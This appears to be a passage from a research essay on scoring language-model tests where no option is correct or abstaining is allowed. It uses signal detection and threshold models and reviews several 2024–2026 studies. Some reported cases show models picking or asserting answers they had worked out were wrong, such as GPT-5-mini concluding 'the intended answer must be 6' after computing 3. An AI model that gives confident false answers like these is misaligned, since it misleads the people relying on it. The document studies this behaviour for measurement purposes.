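| | Present: right | Present: wrong | Present: declined | Absent: answered | Absent: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 130 | 40 | 30 | 80 | 120 |
| Model B | 105 | 15 | 80 | 30 | 170 |

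Model A scores higher than Model B, 65% to 52.5%, on the usual measure of accuracy, which is the share of present-answer items answered correctly. But if each wrong or false answer loses a point, Model A scores 130 − 40 − 80 = 10 and Model B scores 105 − 15 − 30 = 60. Model B scores higher under any penalty above a third of a point. Training a model to maximise one of these scores would therefore reward different behaviour than training it to maximise the other.

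Giving a point for each correct refusal, with no penalties, also favours Model B, by 275 to 250. However, Model A would win under the same rule if more than two thirds of the items had an answer. A single accuracy figure therefore reflects the tester's choice of items as well as the model's behaviour.

*AgentAbstain* reduces this problem by giving credit for a pair only if the agent handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts scores zero, as does one that always refuses. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability *p* gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. But a low paired score does not show whether the agent acted too often or refused too often.

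### Separating skill from readiness to answer

Signal detection theory gives separate measures of discriminability and response bias. It assumes that each item provides some amount of evidence that an answer exists. Across items, this evidence follows a bell curve that is equally wide for absent-answer and present-answer items but centred higher for present-answer items. The respondent answers whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

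Let *H* be the share of present-answer items that the respondent answers at all, rightly or wrongly, and let *F* be the false answer rate. Put the centres of the two curves at +d′/2 and −d′/2, measured in standard deviations, and the threshold at c. The shares of the two curves that lie above the threshold are then *H* and *F*, so

z(*H*) = d′/2 − c

z(*F*) = −d′/2 − c

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.85) = 1.036 and z(0.15) = −1.036. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d′, and adding them gives c:

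d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]/2

A d′ of zero means the respondent answers both kinds of item equally often. A negative c means it leans toward answering, and a positive c means it leans toward abstaining.

Model A answered 170 of the 200 present-answer items and 80 of the 200 absent-answer items, so *H* = 0.85 and *F* = 0.40. Since z(0.85) = 1.036 and z(0.40) = −0.253, its d′ is 1.036 + 0.253, or about 1.29, and its c is −(1.036 − 0.253)/2, or about −0.39. Model B has *H* = 0.60 and *F* = 0.15, which give the same d′ but a c of about +0.39. The two models are equally good at telling whether an answer exists and differ only in their threshold for answering, which is higher for Model B.

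Real models show the same pattern. Dong and colleagues report that on When2Call, a test of when to use a tool, two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of item (0.65 and 0.64). But gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini used it on most items, including many where it should not have.

The meaning of c depends on which response the tester treats as positive. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) treats refusing as the positive response to unsafe requests, so a lower c there means a model refuses more readily. In the formulas above, a lower c means it answers more readily.

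The rule for hedged replies mostly affects c. Suppose Model A hedged 10 of its answers to present-answer items and 20 of its false answers, and the tester counted all 30 as declining. *H* would fall to 0.80 and *F* to 0.30. d′ would rise only slightly, from 1.29 to 1.37, but c would go from −0.39 to −0.16, making the model look far less eager to answer.

### What counts as a hit

The 40 present-answer items on which Model A picked the wrong option count towards *H* because d′ here measures whether a respondent can tell that an answer exists, not whether it knows the answer. Shen and colleagues describe a lineup as combining two decisions, whether the culprit is there and, if so, which face is his. *H* and *F* measure the decision to answer. The share of answers to present-answer items that are right (76% for Model A and 88% for Model B) measures the choice between options.

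Lineup researchers, by contrast, usually count only a correct identification as a hit, and they commonly divide the rate of picks from target-absent lineups by the number of faces (Kellen and McAdoo, 2022, *Toward a more comprehensive modeling of sequential lineups*). Applied to the worked example, this method gives Model A a hit rate of 0.65 and a false alarm rate of 0.20, for a d′ of 1.23. Model B gets 0.525 and 0.075, for a d′ of 1.50. The two models no longer look equally skilled, although only the scoring has changed. A reported d′ therefore means little without a definition of which replies counted as hits and false alarms.

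### The threshold model of lineup decisions

Signal detection theory treats evidence as a matter of degree. The *two-high-threshold model* assumes instead that a witness either detects the truth or does not, and otherwise may guess. Menne, Winter and colleagues (2022), in *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model*, describe it with four probabilities:

- dP, the probability of detecting that the culprit is present
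- dA, the probability of detecting that he is absent
- b, the probability that a witness who has detected neither picks the suspect because he stands out from the fillers
- g, the probability that a witness who has done none of these things guesses

When the culprit is in the lineup, a witness detects him with probability dP and picks him. Otherwise, the witness may pick him because he stands out (probability b) or, failing that, guess (probability g). In a lineup of six, a guess lands on the culprit one time in six. A witness who doesn't guess rejects the lineup. When the culprit is absent, a witness who detects this (probability dA) correctly rejects the lineup. For instance, everyone in the lineup might have a birthmark that the witness knows the culprit lacked. A witness who doesn't detect the absence may again pick someone who stands out (b) or, failing that, guess (g), and either pick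 is a false identification.

Most multiple-choice tests have no equivalent of an innocent suspect, because no wrong option has a special role. The probability b then drops out. For a list of *n* options, the model predicts these shares of replies:

- right answers to present-answer items: dP + (1 − dP) × g/*n*
- wrong answers to present-answer items: (1 − dP) × g × (*n* − 1)/*n*
- declined present-answer items: (1 − dP) × (1 − g)
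- false answers to absent-answer items: (1 − dA) × g

The worked example can be solved by hand. Model A gave wrong answers to 20% of the present-answer items. With two options, half of all guesses are wrong, so it must have guessed on 40%. It declined another 15%, so it failed to detect the answer on 55% of the items, and dP = 0.45. It guessed on 40/55 of the items where it failed to detect the answer, so g is about 0.73. Its false answer rate of 0.40 equals (1 − dA) × 0.73, so dA is also 0.45.

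Model B gave wrong answers to 7.5% of the present-answer items, so it guessed on 15% and declined 40%. Together these are again 55%, so dP = 0.45, but g is only about 0.27. Its dA is also 0.45. Under the threshold model, as under signal detection theory, the two models are therefore equally skilled and Model A answers more readily.

Both research articles give evidence that the four probabilities measure what they are meant to. In one experiment by Winter and colleagues, 742 people watched either 130 seconds or 13 seconds of the staged assault, and dP was higher after the longer film. Other experiments changed how much the suspect stood out, how likely the instructions made the culprit's presence seem, and how easily witnesses could rule out everyone in a target-absent lineup. Each change affected the matching probability, and Menne and colleagues found the same in eight published data sets.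 Both articles tested only people, so they don't show that this holds for language models.

The exact fit to the invented data is not evidence for the model. The reduced version has three unknowns and the data contain three independent shares, so nearly any results would fit. The main exception is a false answer rate higher than g, which would require a negative dA. Such a rate could occur if absent-answer lists held more tempting fillers, which would violate the model's assumption that respondents guess equally often on both kinds of item.

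The model also assumes that guesses are spread evenly across the options, which may not hold when the fillers are plausible. If the filler were so tempting that only a third of Model A's guesses landed on the right answer, the same replies would give dP = 0.55, dA = 0.40 and g = 0.67. The choice of fillers therefore affects the estimates of detection as well as the raw error rates.

### Where the two theories disagree

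Both theories fit Models A and B, but their predictions differ for a model with the same skill and a different readiness to answer. In the threshold model, *H* rises linearly with *F* (with these figures, *H* = *F* + 0.45), whereas in signal detection theory the relation is a curve.

| False answer rate | Present-answer items answered, signal detection | Present-answer items answered, threshold model |
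|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 46% |
| 15% (Model B) | 60% | 60% |
| 27% | 75% | 72% |
| 40% (Model A) | 85% | 85% |
| 54% | 92% | 99% |

Between Models A and B, the predictions of the threshold model and signal detection theory differ by only about three percentage points, too little to detect with 200 items. They differ most for a very cautious model. A tester could threaten a heavy penalty for false answers until the model gave almost none, then measure the share of present-answer items it still answered. The threshold model predicts a share of at least 45%, because it assumes that detecting an answer always leads to giving it. Signal detection theory predicts that the share would keep falling towards zero as the model became more cautious.

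Confidence is another way to test the threshold model against signal detection theory. Under the threshold model every error is a guess, so wrong answers to items that have an answer should show the same spread of confidence as false answers to items that have none. Signal detection theory does not require the two spreads to match.

### What forced choice hides

If the tester instructs Models A and B to always pick an option, and both comply, their results become identical. In the threshold model, the instruction raises g to 1 for both. Each then detects the answer to 45% of the present-answer items and guesses half of the rest correctly, scoring 72.5% (145 of 200). Each also gives a false answer to all 200 absent-answer items. These results do not show that Model A guesses more often than Model B when allowed not to answer.

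The signal detection formulas fail too, because *H* and *F* both equal 1 and z(1) is infinite. Researchers usually avoid infinite values with a *log-linear correction*, which adds half an item to the number answered and one item to the total. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* uses it, and *Rescaling confidence* (2026) recommends standard corrections for extreme rates in studies of models' confidence. Here, the correction changes 200 out of 200 to 200.5 out of 201. Both models then have a d′ of 0 and a c of −2.81, which depend only on the instruction and the number of items. A tester limited to forced choice can still compare models' confidence in their picks, as the first trick-pair experiment did with students.

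### How many items are enough

A false answer rate is an estimate from a sample of items. For a rate *p* measured on *N* items, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). For Model A's 40% on 200 items, this is 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60/200), or about 7 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

This uncertainty also affects the other scores. Model A's d′ is 1.29, plus or minus about 0.28, and its c is −0.39, plus or minus about 0.14. The example therefore has enough items to show that A and B differ in readiness, but not enough to establish that their skill is the same.

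These margins are valid only if the items are independent. Twenty questions made from one template, or one question asked in four rotations, provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. To account for this, Laubrock kept all texts derived from the same original together when estimating uncertainty.

### Answer probabilities as evidence

Psychologists can't observe a person's inner sense of evidence, so they infer it from choices and confidence ratings. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token as it writes, and these probabilities might provide a direct measure. Cacioli used the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer as the evidence for that answer. Three small models each answered 8,000 trivia and search-engine questions at seven settings, for 168,000 trials.

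The setting was *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. At a low temperature, the model nearly always writes the most likely token, while at a high temperature it often writes others. Cacioli expected temperature to work like the rewards and penalties that psychologists use to make people more or less cautious, changing c but not the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

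Raising the temperature changed both c and how well log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones. For the base version of Llama 3 on the trivia questions, c rose from −2.51 at the lowest temperature to −1.43 at the highest. Over the same range, the chance that a right answer had a higher log-probability than a wrong one rose from 75% to 86%. But the share of correct answers fell from 59% to 34%, so the model had not become more knowledgeable. A higher temperature changes which answers the model writes, so each temperature compares a different set of right and wrong answers. It also spreads out the log-probabilities. Changing the temperature is therefore not equivalent to changing a person's rewards and penalties, which can make the person more cautious but leaves the stimulus the same.

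Log-probability is also an imperfect measure of evidence. When Cacioli had the models score fixed answers, the correct answers generally got no higher log-probabilities than the models' own mistakes, but much higher ones than wrong answers drawn at random. The scores therefore carried some information about which answers were true, but they also depended on how closely the wording matched what the model would produce itself. In an absent-answer test, an invented answer in a model's own words may therefore look well supported.

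Cacioli's questions all had answers, and the "signal" was a correct answer from the model, so the study measured whether a model's probabilities separate its right answers from its wrong ones. To study absent answers, a researcher could compare how strongly a model favours answering over declining on matched pairs. The study also tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and its scoring program missed many matches, which makes the absolute figures unreliable. Cacioli argues that the misses affected every temperature equally, but this is doubtful because the answers changed with temperature.

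The study also found that the evidence for right answers varied more than the evidence for wrong ones in all 42 conditions, whereas the standard formula for d′ assumes that both vary equally. If present-answer and absent-answer items differed in the same way, d′ would change with a model's caution alone. Suppose the evidence from absent-answer items varied only 0.6 times as much as that from present-answer items, which is within the range Cacioli found for the models trained to follow instructions. A model whose threshold rose until its false answer rate fell from 40% to 15% would then gain about 0.31 in d′ without getting better at telling the items apart. Testers can check for this by measuring the same model at several levels of caution.

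### How well the separation holds

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends signal detection measures for AI systems where possible, but notes that they depend on the theory's assumptions being at least tenable. The central assumption is that a change in readiness (c) doesn't affect discriminability (d′), and Laubrock's experiment tested this directly. Changing the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% moved c by 1.19 on average and d′ by only 0.14, in no consistent direction. The changes in d′ were still too large to attribute to chance in 28 of the 72 comparisons. Changing the order of the two possible answers moved c by 0.78 and d′ by 0.16 on average.

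Cacioli also tried a prompt that asked for caution. The two instruction-trained models refused 8% to 11% of the questions, but c hardly moved and discriminability fell by 0.11 to 0.25. The evidence so far supports treating d′ and c as roughly separate when the prompt states how common each kind of item is, but gives less reason to do so for other changes.

If a model gives nearly the same answer to everything, the test can be scored using the probabilities the model gave to each answer instead of the answers themselves. Laubrock did this, as models gave nearly uniform answers in 23 of 36 conditions with the plain prompt. Several models favoured "AI" more strongly for human texts than for AI texts, which produced a negative d′. A general preference for one answer can't cause this, because it would affect both kinds of text alike. In an absent-answer test, a clearly negative d′ would mean that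 something about the absent-answer items made the model more likely to answer.

### When the present-answer items are too easy

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether models can tell their own words from a user's. In some trials the model received a pair of words and copied the second, and in others it received one word and supplied the second itself. It then had to say where the second word had come from. Answering that the word was its own counted as a hit if the model had supplied it, and as a false alarm if the user had.

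In the first experiment, all six models recognised every one of their own words, probably because those words were still in the conversation. The log-linear correction lowered these perfect hit rates to about 0.997, which gives a z of 2.75. As Ranjan and colleagues warn, d′ then reflects only false alarms, and neither d′ nor c can separate skill from bias. With z(*H*) fixed at 2.75, c always equals d′/2 − 2.75, so it adds no information once d′ is known.

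The same thing happens in an absent-answer test if the present-answer items are so easy that every model answers all of them. Two models with false answer rates of 10% and 40% would have d′ values of about 4.03 and 3.00, but the first might be only more cautious, not more skilled. Harder present-answer items would be needed to tell which. The value of d′ also depends on the length of such a test, because a perfect record gives a corrected z of 2.33 on 50 items and 3.29 on 1,000.

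In the second experiment, Ranjan and colleagues asked about the words only after a whole series of pairs, and no model scored perfectly. Without feedback, most models had a d′ near zero, although Llama 3.3 reached about 2.0 on the shorter series. In both experiments, some models miscopied the user's word, so the later question about its source no longer had the answer that the researchers assumed. No scoring formula can fix this problem. Gemma 3 12B made this mistake in 63% of the relevant trials in one condition of the first experiment. A test based on a supplied document has a similar weakness, since a model that misreads the passage may be answering a different question. Asking the model to quote the relevant lines would help to identify such cases.

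### Comparing readiness across tests

A value of c describes a model's behaviour on a particular set of items. Its zero point lies midway between the average present-answer and absent-answer items, so more tempting fillers move the zero point even if the model doesn't change. Dong and colleagues argue that values of c from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

One solution is to calculate the evidence for each item by a rule. In one such test, a tool moves a physical state, such as the dampness of a room, a number of steps closer to normal or further from it. Steps away from normal count as negative, and using the tool is right only if the number is above zero. A curve is then fitted to how often a model answers yes at each number of steps. The steepness of the curve measures discriminability, and the point where it crosses 50% measures readiness to act. That point has the same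 meaning for every model. Of 21 models with a clear result, 18 answered yes less often than the rule warranted.

Some of this apparent caution was only a tendency to answer "no". Dong and colleagues also asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" favoured using it. For 4 of the 16 models tested this way, the tendency to answer "no" explained nearly all of the caution, while the other 12 stayed cautious under both wordings. An absent-answer test can include the same check by asking on some items whether the list contains a correct answer, and on others whether the correct answer is missing.

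## Choice tests in which every option is wrong and declining is not offered

When every option in a forced-choice test is wrong, any model that follows the instructions gives a false answer every time, so the test can distinguish between models only if some of them disobey. A language model can easily disobey because it replies in text and can write "neither is right" whatever the instructions say. In three studies from 2024, researchers gave models questions with no true answer and recorded their picks and objections. Those models are now old, so their rates are weak evidence about current models.

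### Sums with two wrong totals

In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models addition problems with two wrong totals as options, such as 59 + 63 with the options 117 and 123. The prompt told the model to respond "solely with A or B", so the model could object only by breaking that rule. The researchers also warned the model that the answer might not be among the options, ordered it to choose exactly one option, or added neither sentence. They counted a reply as a rejection if the model wrote that neither total was right or gave the right total. In a control version, one of the two totals was right.

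| Model | Rejected both, after a warning | Rejected both, nothing added | Rejected both, told to choose one | Correct when the right total was listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 0.1% | 0% | 100% |
| o1-mini | 39% | 42% | 18% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 65% | 57% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 100% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, base | 100% | 99% | 95.5% | 100% |
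| Qwen2-Math-7B, preference-trained | 53% | 16% | 16% | 89% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, base | 99% | 92% | 94.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, instruction-trained | 30% | 12% | 42.5% | 86% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, preference-trained | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both solved every sum when the right total was listed, and almost never objected when it was missing and the prompt gave no warning. When the prompt warned that the right total might be missing, it still required them to answer A or B. GPT-4o kept to this format, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly always broke it.

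Telling models to choose one option did not always make them more compliant. Llama 3.1-405B rejected 42.5% of the items with no added instruction and 91.5% when told to choose one. Small changes in wording also affected the rates. On two-digit sums, Góral and colleagues tried six phrasings of the instruction to answer only A or B. Llama's rejection rate rose from 42.5% with the original phrasing to 80% averaged over all six, while the rate for the base version of Qwen2-Math-7B fell from 98% to 82%. A rate from a single prompt is therefore a poor measure of a model's general tendency.

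The last five rows of the table compare stages of training. A *base model* has learned only to continue text. Developers usually go on to train it to follow instructions, and often train it further on people's preferences between replies. Góral and colleagues conclude that this later training can weaken a model's critical judgement. But base models may also reject more options because they are worse at following instructions. A model that ignores the order to reply with one letter has more room to show that it knows the total. In one reply, the base Qwen2-Math-7B wrote that 122 was not listed, then wrote and answered more sums, apparently continuing a worksheet. Later training also does not always suppress objections, since the preference-trained DeepSeekMath got a perfect score.

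People sometimes follow such instructions too. Góral and colleagues gave 50 volunteers 30 sums, three of which had no right option. The volunteers were told to choose A or B, but they typed their replies into a text box and so could object. Góral and colleagues report that volunteers caught 2.02 of the three on average, that 14 people caught none, and that 15 missed exactly one. These figures cannot all be right, because with 14 people catching none and 15 catching two, the average could be at most 1.86. Their claim that over 80% of the volunteers struggled appears to count everyone who made any mistake on the 30 sums.

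### Choosing the least wrong option

Models may pick wrong options because they treat a multiple-choice question as a ranking task. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* hypothesizes that a model picks the option it rates most correct without ruling out the others. This works when the right option is listed, but otherwise it produces the least incorrect option. The paper suggests that this tendency comes from training, in which models learn to predict the most likely next word and to choose the best option, but not to treat that option as the only correct one.

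To test the idea, the researchers took questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly however the options were ordered. They then asked the model about each option as a separate true-or-false question. On the MMLU questions, GPT-4o accepted 95% of the right options and rejected 73% of the wrong ones. LLaMA 3 70B accepted 97% of the right options but rejected only 42% of the wrong ones.

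The models had no instruction to accept any option, so obedience to a forced choice can't explain these errors, but a general tendency to say "yes" might. If every reply that was not a rejection was a "yes", LLaMA 3 70B has a d′ of about 1.7, which means it could tell right options from wrong ones fairly well, and a c of about −1.1, which means it leaned heavily towards accepting both. Reversing the question on some items would show how much of this lean comes from the word "yes".

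The researchers also examined the probability that four open models gave to "yes" as the next word. For each model, they averaged this probability over the right options it accepted and, separately, over the wrong options it accepted, using only the most convincing wrong option for each question. For LLaMA 3 70B on MMLU, the averages were 23.6% for right options and 20.3% for wrong ones. Across all four models and both sets of questions, the average for wrong options was between 84% and 99% of the average for right ones. This fits the idea that the models rank the right option first and some wrong options close behind.

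But these probabilities are weak evidence that wrong options generally come close, because the averages leave out every wrong option that the model rejected. A model that wrongly accepted only one option in a hundred, with high confidence, could produce the same ratio. The paper's formula also doesn't match its text. The text describes the model's confidence when it wrongly accepts an option, but the formula for wrong options uses the probability of "no" when "no" was the more likely reply, which would measure confidence in correct rejections.

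Two further checks used questions that the models had got wrong. When the researchers asked for every correct option, the models' selections included the right one 79% to 94% of the time. The models may have considered it a close second, but a model that selects most options would also achieve this. In the other check, the researchers replaced the wrong option a model had picked with meaningless text. The model then chose the right option in 31% to 58% of cases. Random guessing among the three remaining real options would give about 33%. The higher figures suggest that the right option was often the model's second choice, but the lowest are no better than chance.

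The paper's test without a correct option allowed the models to decline. The researchers replaced the right option with meaningless text and told the models that they could reply "no answer", which GPT-4o did about 60% of the time and GPT-4o mini about 33%. When they replaced the right option with "none of the above", GPT-4o chose it on 60% to 69% of the questions. On the rest, it generally picked an option it had never chosen when the right one was listed, as the ranking hypothesis predicts.

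The sums support the hypothesis less strongly. If models picked the least wrong total, they should usually have picked the one nearer the correct answer. Góral and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1-70B together did so in 2,162 of the 4,014 cases where one total was nearer. That is 54%, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. A model that can compute the correct total may treat both options as wrong without favoring the nearer one. In one of the paper's other conditions, the model picked A every time, which suggests that it defaulted to a position rather than comparing the options.

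The written reasoning of newer models sometimes shows them ranking the options. Kim and Jung describe a question for which GPT-5-mini correctly calculated a sum of about 1.582. The list did not include 1.581, so the model picked 1.618 and wrote that this was the closest choice. On another question, it found the right answer, 3, and wrote that 3 was not listed. It then brought up a related problem whose answer is 6 and concluded that "the intended answer must be 6". The model seems to have treated the list as containing the right answer and the question as wrong. The instructions allowed it to abstain in both cases.

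*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) describes similar behaviour in tests that included "Something else" as an option. Models repeated a calculation until the result matched a listed number instead of choosing that option. This happened in about 29% of Gemma's multiple-choice replies and 14% of Llama's. A model that only ranked the options would have no reason to recalculate.

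### Agreement about invented subjects

Models can also rank options when none is true. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 college subjects and name the "correct" option for each. The models then answered their own and each other's questions in new conversations. One question about the sacred texts of the "Zorban faith" asked which celestial event heralds the return of the Enlightened Sage Paulasha, with options such as "The Eclipse of the Twin Moons" and "The Rising of the Blue Comet". Any answer is false, even one that matches the option the question's writer named as correct.

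The prompt required a single letter and did not mention refusing. Some models refused anyway, and Zhou and colleagues counted those replies separately. When models answered, they matched the writer's choice 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. In a second version, the writer first wrote a paragraph about the invented concept, then based the question on it. Agreement rose to 86%, although the answering model never saw the paragraph.

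Some of this agreement came from clues in the options. For most of the models that wrote questions, the "correct" option was the longest in more than half of the questions based on a paragraph. But always choosing the longest option would not have produced 86% agreement. Three AI researchers tried to guess the answers to 340 questions and scored well below the models.

Zhou and colleagues measured how likely four open models were to give each option as a reply when shown the question without the list of options. Picking the most likely option would have matched the writer on only 32% to 34% of the questions written without a paragraph. The models therefore probably chose by comparing the options with each other, as they would in a ranking.

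This agreement did not require instruction training. The base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B matched the writers about as often as their instruction-trained versions did, while most models from before ChatGPT performed near chance. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the shared preferences come from recent models' pretraining text.

The experiment shows that models agree on which option fits best, but not that they believed the concepts were real. A student who has never heard of the Zorban faith could also try to guess which answer the examiner wanted. Not all the questions were purely fictional either, since one chemistry question was about quantum tunnelling, which is real.

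### Obeying or asserting

The main objection to all forced-choice results is that a model may pick tin because it was told to choose, even if it would not call tin a liquid. Góral and colleagues tested this objection by removing the instruction to respond only with A or B from three prompts designed to test deference to authority. The model's rejection rate rose from 0% to 39% on the first prompt, from 9% to 84% on the second and from 0% to 95% on the third. The model therefore probably made many of its earlier picks because it was told to respond only with A or B.

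In another test, random nouns such as "chair" and "apple" replaced the wrong totals. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked one every time. These two models were probably not claiming that the noun was the sum, so their choice of a wrong number is also weak evidence of what they would assert freely. Llama 3.1-405B and the base Qwen2-Math-7B rejected the nouns every time.

Some responses included more than a letter. When Góral and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning before the letter, Claude 3 Haiku worked out that 59 + 63 is 122 but then wrote that the answer was "B. 123", even though it had room to object. This is a single example, and asking for reasoning greatly increased objections overall.

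Models also disobeyed selectively. Without a warning, GPT-4o never rejected the wrong totals, but under the same rule it rejected 88% of 50 questions in which both options were unsafe or blatantly wrong, such as two dangerous ways to use bleach. When told that it must choose one, it still rejected 68%. Claude 3 Opus rejected only 2.5% of the wrong totals when the researchers added nothing, yet it refused 56% of the questions that Zhou and colleagues' models wrote without a paragraph. Both models could therefore break the required format, so inability to object does not explain why they rarely or never rejected the wrong totals. Góral and colleagues found similarly low rejection rates on medical exam questions, so a serious subject was not enough to prompt objections.

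A follow-up question would test more directly whether a model asserts the wrong option or picks it only because the test requires a choice. After a model picks tin, a tester could start a new conversation and ask whether tin is liquid at room temperature. "No" would suggest that the model picked tin only because it had to choose, while "yes" would be a false assertion made without that pressure. Asking the same question about correct options would show whether the model tends to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the option.

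None of the three 2024 studies includes this check on a model's own forced picks. The true-or-false questions about single options come closest. Zhou and colleagues also asked models whether the paragraphs about invented concepts described real ones. Models answered "no" more often than they chose an added option stating that the concept did not exist. Some models may therefore have identified a concept as invented and still answered a question about it. But a whole paragraph contains more clues than a question, and a model that called every paragraph fictional would have scored perfectly on the paragraph test.

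*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) contains follow-up questions that testers could adapt. After a model chooses "Unknown", one follow-up removes that option and requires the model to choose from the rest. Another asks whether the model found the question too difficult or thought it had no answer. Using the first follow-up on questions whose options are all wrong would give testers two replies to the same question, one when the model could decline and one when it could not.

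Measuring confidence could also help, but only if it is confidence that the chosen option is true. Góral and colleagues compared the probabilities of the models' replies with and without the warning that the answer might be missing. The warning raised GPT-4o's confidence and lowered GPT-4o mini's. Neither result shows whether the model would rate its chosen option as true, because a model can assign a high probability to one letter even if it would rate both options as false. It would be better to ask the model how likely its chosen option is to be correct, and to allow zero as an answer.

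### Newer models

The decision models in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) return only a probability for each listed choice, so they cannot state that every choice is wrong. The probabilities must add up to 1, so a high one means only that the model favored that choice over the others. Their HotpotQA results showed that the models can be fairly confident when forced to pick from a list of wrong choices and still reject the list when allowed to.

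One of these models, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, can refuse to choose from a list. The researchers sent it 31,435 lists of randomly chosen wrong options, 9,975 of which also included "none of the above", and it refused 14,420. Even if it refused every list with "none of the above", it must also have refused at least about 21% of the others. But a refusal doesn't prove that the model detected a missing answer, because it gives no reason for refusing and also refused about 5% of lists made up of five copies of a correct choice.

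No one seems to have published a repeat of the A-or-B test on chat models from 2025 or 2026. Kim and Jung came closest. They reused the 400 MMLU questions that Góral and colleagues had selected, but excluded 60 because the answer key was wrong or another option might also be correct. Some of the "wrong" options in the 2024 test may therefore have been right. Kim and Jung also told models to abstain if no option was correct, which the 2024 test did not do.

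GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option in 46.5% of its replies, and in 42.2% on questions it had reliably solved when the right option was listed. It was not told to answer only A or B, so obedience to a forced choice cannot explain these picks. It is still unknown how often it would object if given that instruction.

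## Choice tests that allow "none of the above"

When a test lets a model decline to choose, obedience no longer explains why it picks a wrong option. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) shows how much permission to decline matters by using the same questions with and without it. In the easiest of its three sets, five models answered 1,000 four-option questions about children's stories. The researchers then deleted the right option. In one condition they added "none-of-them" to the list, in another they told the model it could reply "none-of-them", and in the last they gave no hint. The table gives the percentage of replies they counted as correct.

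| | Right option listed | Deleted, no hint | Deleted, hint in instructions | Deleted, hint as an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7 | 41.3 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.3 | 60.3 | 62.2 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.2 | 50.1 | 3.8 | 43.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5 | 33.6 | 30.3 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 39.0 | 15.9 | 15.3 | 4.3 |
| People | 100 | 93 | 97 | 96 |

Telling models they could answer "none-of-them" nearly doubled GPT-4o's score but helped the other models little or not at all. Part of the reason is the scoring. Without this hint, the researchers graded the replies by hand and gave credit both for saying that no option was right and for supplying the missing answer. With the hint, only "none-of-them" counted. The open models often wrote their own answer instead, so Llama's score of 3.8% does not mean that it gave false answers to the other 96% of the questions. The no-hint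 condition was also not strictly forced choice, since the prompt asked for "the correct option(s)" without requiring the model to pick one.

A scoring program can also misread answers that a model supplies itself. In one example, the missing answer was "Rick" and the remaining options were Bob, James and Stephanie. Some replies were "D. Rick", using the unused letter, and others were "C. Rick". A program that reads only the letter would record "C. Rick" as Stephanie.

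The human scores come from four people who each answered 25 questions per condition. This sample is too small to give a precise rate, but even the lowest human score in each condition was well above the best model's.

All five models did far worse on the two harder sets. In one, GPT-4o sorted bank customers' messages into the right one of 77 categories 69% of the time, but when the right category was missing, it replied "none-of-them" to at most 6% of messages. Some of the 76 remaining categories were close in meaning, so a few of its picks may have been defensible. In the other set, the models had to choose which of four equations belonged in a research paper. GPT-4 had written the wrong equations, and the researchers kept a question only if at least one of them fooled GPT-4. GPT-4o found the right equation only 45% of the time, so it is not surprising that it seldom detected when the equation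 was missing.

Llama 3 8B scored higher on the equations when the right one was missing and "none-of-them" was an option (39%) than when the right one was there (30%). In a control on 250 of the questions, the researchers kept the right equation and replaced a wrong one with "none-of-them", and Llama's accuracy fell to 15%. It apparently picked "none-of-them" often whether or not that was correct, so without the control, the 39% could have been mistaken for skill at recognizing that the right equation was missing.

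### Questions about pictures

Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, ran a similar comparison on models that answer questions about images. They removed the right option from 820 questions and gave a model credit only if it handled both the original and the altered version correctly, in every rotation of the options.

| | No hint | "None of the above" as an option | "None of the above" in the instructions |
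|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.6% | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| CogVLM 17B | 0.5% | 39.3% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 53.2% | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4V | 49.0% | 50.5% | 56.1% |

LLaVA-1.5 almost never objected unless the prompt mentioned the possibility, whereas GPT-4V did about as well without a hint. The drop for LLaVA-NeXT 34B was probably due mostly to the instruction in that condition to answer directly with a letter, rather than to the option itself. Miyai and colleagues had found in preliminary tests that this instruction made models much worse at withholding an answer. A fair comparison would have used it in every condition or in none.

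They also gave models options taken from unrelated questions, which should be easy to reject. With "none of the above" as an option, GPT-4V scored 15 points higher on these than on related wrong options. CogVLM scored 21 points lower, so tempting options cannot be the main cause of its failures.

### Twenty-eight models on one exam

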